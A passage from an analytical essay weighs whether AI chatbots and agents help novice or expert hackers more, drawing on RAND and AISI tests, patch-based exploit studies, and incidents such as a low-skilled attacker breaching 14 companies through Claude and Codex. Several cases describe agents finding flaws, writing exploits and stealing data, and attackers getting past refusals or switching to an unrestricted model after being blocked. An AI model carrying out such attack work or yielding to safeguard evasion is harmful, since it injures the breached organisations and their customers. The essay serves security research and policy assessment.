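| Basque and colleagues | About two years' experience | About six years' experience | Code-reading features and chatbot | Everyone, on one random program |
| Tang and colleagues | Little experience with AI | More experience with AI | Assistant with some tools | Anyone who wished |
| Hack The Box | Lower-ranked teams | Top-ranked teams | Agents | Teams that chose to |

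The results probably differ partly because the experiments define "novice" differently. AI might help most when people know the basics but not the details, since a complete beginner may not know what to ask and an expert may not need the answer. That would explain why the novices in the code-reading experiment gained so much while many beginners in the student competition made no progress. RAND's trial fits this explanation less well, because technical participants seemed to gain less than novices, but that difference may not be real.

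The tools also differed, which could be why the large gains for skilled people appear in the competition with agents and not in the experiments with chatbots. A chatbot mainly supplies knowledge, which experts already have. An agent also does the work, and an expert has plenty of work to hand over and can tell sooner than a novice when the agent is stuck.

The type of task affects which gains can be measured. Experts who would have solved a challenge anyway can only save time, whereas novices can go from failing to succeeding. Saving time helps in a competition with 36 challenges, because a fast team can move on to the next one, but it doesn't affect the results of a trial that records only whether people finish an attack chain. This can't be the whole explanation, however, since novices' speed also improved more than experts' in RAND's data.

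The two experiments that assigned AI at random both suggest that novices improved more, and they deserve more weight than the competition data. But neither included expert hackers using agents, the group for which the competition data suggest the largest gains in speed.

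## Can unskilled people now carry out real attacks with AI agents?

Most experiments in which people hacked with AI used chatbots, which leave the work to the user. An agent does the work itself, so the user's skill should matter less, and those results may no longer apply. Tang and colleagues saw an early sign of this when an autonomous agent scored high enough that it would have finished second in a student competition.

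### RAND's retest

Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges from RAND's human trial to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on two publicly available models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process hung.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That is plausible, but researchers ran the agent, and they may have recognised a hung process sooner than a beginner would. Novices with chatbots almost never succeeded on the harder challenges, so a trial that gave them this agent would probably find a large gain. RAND has not reported such a trial, and it did not measure what experts would gain. Experts might only save time on challenges that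 the agent solves alone.

The retest may also have made the agent look slightly better than it was, because one model used progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved time and money. But the total cost was less than $20, so even a much higher true cost would be trivial.

### AISI's tests

In 2024, the best public models made no progress on most types of university-level challenge that AISI gave them. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of AISI's expert-level challenges and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 68.6%, according to the gentic news article *GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos in Enterprise Cyber Attack Tests, AISI Finds*.

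AISI also tests whether agents can carry out long attacks from start to finish on simulated networks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a company network that takes 32 steps to take over. With the same computing budget, the oldest model, GPT-4o, completed 1.7 steps on average, and the newest, Opus 4.6, completed 9.8. The best single run reached step 22. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about six hours to get that far and 14 hours to complete the whole attack. On a simulated industrial control system, even the newest models averaged fewer than two of seven steps.

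The same study found that models got further when AISI let them work for longer. Multiplying the budget by a given factor added about the same amount of progress each time, with no sign of levelling off. Raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) improved results by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator. A novice can therefore pay for a better attack without learning anything, though an expert also has other ways to improve one.

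In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the company network. A later version completed it in six of ten attempts and the industrial system in three of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted weak route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours, while its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

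*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agents received only a goal. They worked out new techniques and built some of their own tools, so this test is much better evidence of independent skill than the 2024 tests.

But the conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking requests. The network had automated protection but no security staff to respond. A setup error gave the models access to internal systems from the start, although they had no passwords. AISI regards this as equivalent to starting with a foothold in the network, so the test does not show that the models could have got in from outside. Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and that AISI thought a person steering the agent might improve the results. If so, a skilled person would presumably improve them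 more than a novice would.

### Exploits built from patches

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports what is in effect a much harder version of the 2024 one-day test. When a company releases a patch for a flaw, an attacker can compare the old and new software, work out what the flaw was and attack systems that have not installed the patch. This used to require rare expertise and often weeks of work. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, gave models the patches but no internet access, so the models could not look up an existing exploit, as GPT-4 may have done.

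On 18 patches for part of the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview wrote eight working exploits in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 wrote two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote one each. On 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is secret, Mythos Preview wrote eight exploits at an average cost of about $2,000. No other model wrote any. GPT-4 had exploited a larger share of the flaws it was tested on, 13 out of 15, but most of those flaws had short exploits online.

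Xiao and colleagues go beyond their results when they write that a lone operator without specialised expertise can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars. The model failed on more than half of the patches, the Firefox exploits took 12 hours, and the Windows ones cost $15,700 in total. Specialists had also prepared the test systems and the tools the model used.

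Novices may not gain the most from this. They can now obtain exploits they could never have written, while experts save weeks of work on each one. But the Windows exploits only help someone who already has a limited account on the machine, and the Firefox exploits ran against one component, not the full browser. Xiao and colleagues point out that an attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and evade detection. Experts already know how to do those things, so an easily obtained exploit may be more useful to them.

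### What the tests leave out

People who defend networks or study attackers have several reasons to doubt that these results apply to real attacks. The most obvious is that a real company may have staff who watch for intruders and throw them out. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that Zero Energy had no such team, so AISI could not test whether a model would keep its access or do real damage on a live network. An attack that takes 15 hours gives defenders plenty of time to react. Sperisen and colleagues accept this objection and want future tests to include active defenders. One reply is that many small organisations have nobody watching for intruders, and unskilled attackers are most likely to target them.

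The sceptics have better evidence on avoiding detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of the tasks on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its evasion score rose only from 51% to 52%. It also failed against fully hardened targets. An expert who knows what defenders look for can make up for an agent's poor evasion, but a novice can't. Poor evasion matters less if the attacker only wants to copy some data and leave, because the theft may be over before anyone investigates.

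Unlike participants in a test, real attackers also have to choose their targets. Agents can now do some of this. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking attacker whose agent searched for vulnerable systems, found exploit tools and started attacks without human intervention. But the attacker carried out the attacks with confirmed impact by hand, so success in this case still depended on the person's skill.

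Breaking in does not by itself earn an attacker money. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) argue in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that coding is a fairly marginal skill in cybercrime, and that organisation, administration and business sense matter more. On the forums they studied, members often announced that they had finished a piece of software with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Agents can suggest ways to profit from stolen data, but I know of no strong reason to think this replaces contacts and experience. Attacks that earn nothing still harm the victims whose data is stolen.

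Access to the best models is another obstacle. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected users, and Thesis9 reports that OpenAI reserves the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra for approved security users. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to bypass its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also says that it places stricter limits on accounts it considers risky. Such controls had an effect in Unit 42's case. The attacker had also set up American models, but OpenAI's safeguards blocked his requests and the company disabled a linked account, according to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*.

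He used DeepSeek, a Chinese model, instead. RAND's agent also ran on public models, so restricting the strongest models does not prevent attacks on poorly defended systems. It probably does more to protect well-defended systems, at least until less restricted models become as capable.

### Attackers with little skill

Adrian Sanabria, who advises companies on likely attacks, argues in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (2026) that attacks already require less skill. He says there have long been more easy targets than attackers with time to exploit them. For example, the criminals who hacked Uber in 2016 had over 100,000 working passwords and other credentials, but used only two sets before their arrest. If agents do the work, attackers will hit many more of these easy targets. Sanabria originally worried mainly about professional criminals, but now thinks unskilled attackers benefit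 too.

His main evidence comes from NorForge, a consulting firm that found criminals using Cairn, an open-source agent tool. Some of their instructions were only a few words long and named little more than the kind of data they wanted, but Cairn still found credit card details and cryptocurrency. About 90% of the attacks failed, but at $4.17 per target, each successful one cost around $50. The flaws were mostly basic, so Rohlf's old question about existing tools applies here too. A free scanner might have found many of the same flaws, but the criminals would then have had to work out what to do next themselves.

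A second case offers better evidence of how skilled the attacker was, because investigators recovered the full logs of more than 1,000 agent sessions. The attacker had copied Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex onto someone else's server, and the server's owner found them and passed the files to researchers at OALABS. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, he often gave only vague instructions, and Claude looked for flaws, wrote the exploits and collected the data. He also asked Claude to edit a CV with his full name on it. The agents refused his requests only ten times, and he got past most of these refusals.

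This is strong evidence that someone with little apparent skill can carry out real attacks, though he was probably not a complete beginner. He had taken over other people's agent installations and knew how to run them on a hacked server. The logs do not show whether he made any money.

### Attackers with more skill

Other recorded attacks look more like experts saving time. Google's September 2026 threat report describes a group called TeamPCP that used a coding chatbot to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours. TeamPCP was a skilled group that had developed its own malware and repeatedly compromised widely used software libraries. The headline of SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* might suggest that such attackers are unskilled, but in TeamPCP's case "lesser-resourced" may mean short of staff.

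Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a similar case, in which Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign while a human operator directed groups of agents. The decisions left to the operator may have been the hardest, so this share doesn't show how much skill the operator needed. The security company Gambit, which investigated attacks on seven companies, also saw experienced criminals use agents to skip slow manual steps, according to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*. Cisco Talos, another security research team, found that attackers who used AI varied widely in sophistication, depending on their own knowledge.

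We can't count these cases to find out whether novices or experts gain more, because attackers who get caught are not typical. Investigators learned about the Cairn users and the man with the CV because these attackers were careless. Skilled attackers make fewer such mistakes, so novices are probably overrepresented in the best-documented cases. AI companies see only what happens on their own services, so they miss anyone who runs an open model on private hardware. Novices whose agents achieve nothing rarely make the news, which makes success look more common than it is.

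### What criminals say to each other

Cybercrime forums provide evidence about people who haven't been caught. Hughes and colleagues collected 97,895 threads related to AI from November 2022 to December 2025 and closely read about 3,200 of them. They found that AI coding tools mainly saved time for people who could already program, while less skilled members got more use out of ready-made scripts. They found no credible accounts of anyone using a model to discover new flaws, and little sign that chatbots sold for crime had helped beginners.

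Google concluded in 2025 that the growing market for such tools had lowered the barrier for less sophisticated attackers. The forum study by Hughes and colleagues is more convincing on this point because they looked at what users said about the tools, which can sell well without working. One seller admitted that his product was just an unrestricted version of ChatGPT.

Hughes and colleagues then added data up to July 2026. Many forum members had begun to use Claude, but mostly for ordinary programming. Beginners complained that they still needed expertise to get anything useful from it. Members who discussed agents mostly wanted to automate dull administrative work. The researchers also found that safeguards made AI harder to misuse, because methods for getting round them often stopped working within days.

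People who profit from AI might keep quiet about it. The researchers considered this but thought that sellers of criminal tools would have advertised any real success, which seems right. Timing is a bigger problem, because the data end five months before AISI's Zero Energy results, and attackers had had little time to adopt the agents that did so well in RAND's retest. The study also leaves out organised crime and state groups. And if an agent does everything for an unskilled attacker, he has less reason to ask a forum for help, so this kind of evidence may miss such attackers.
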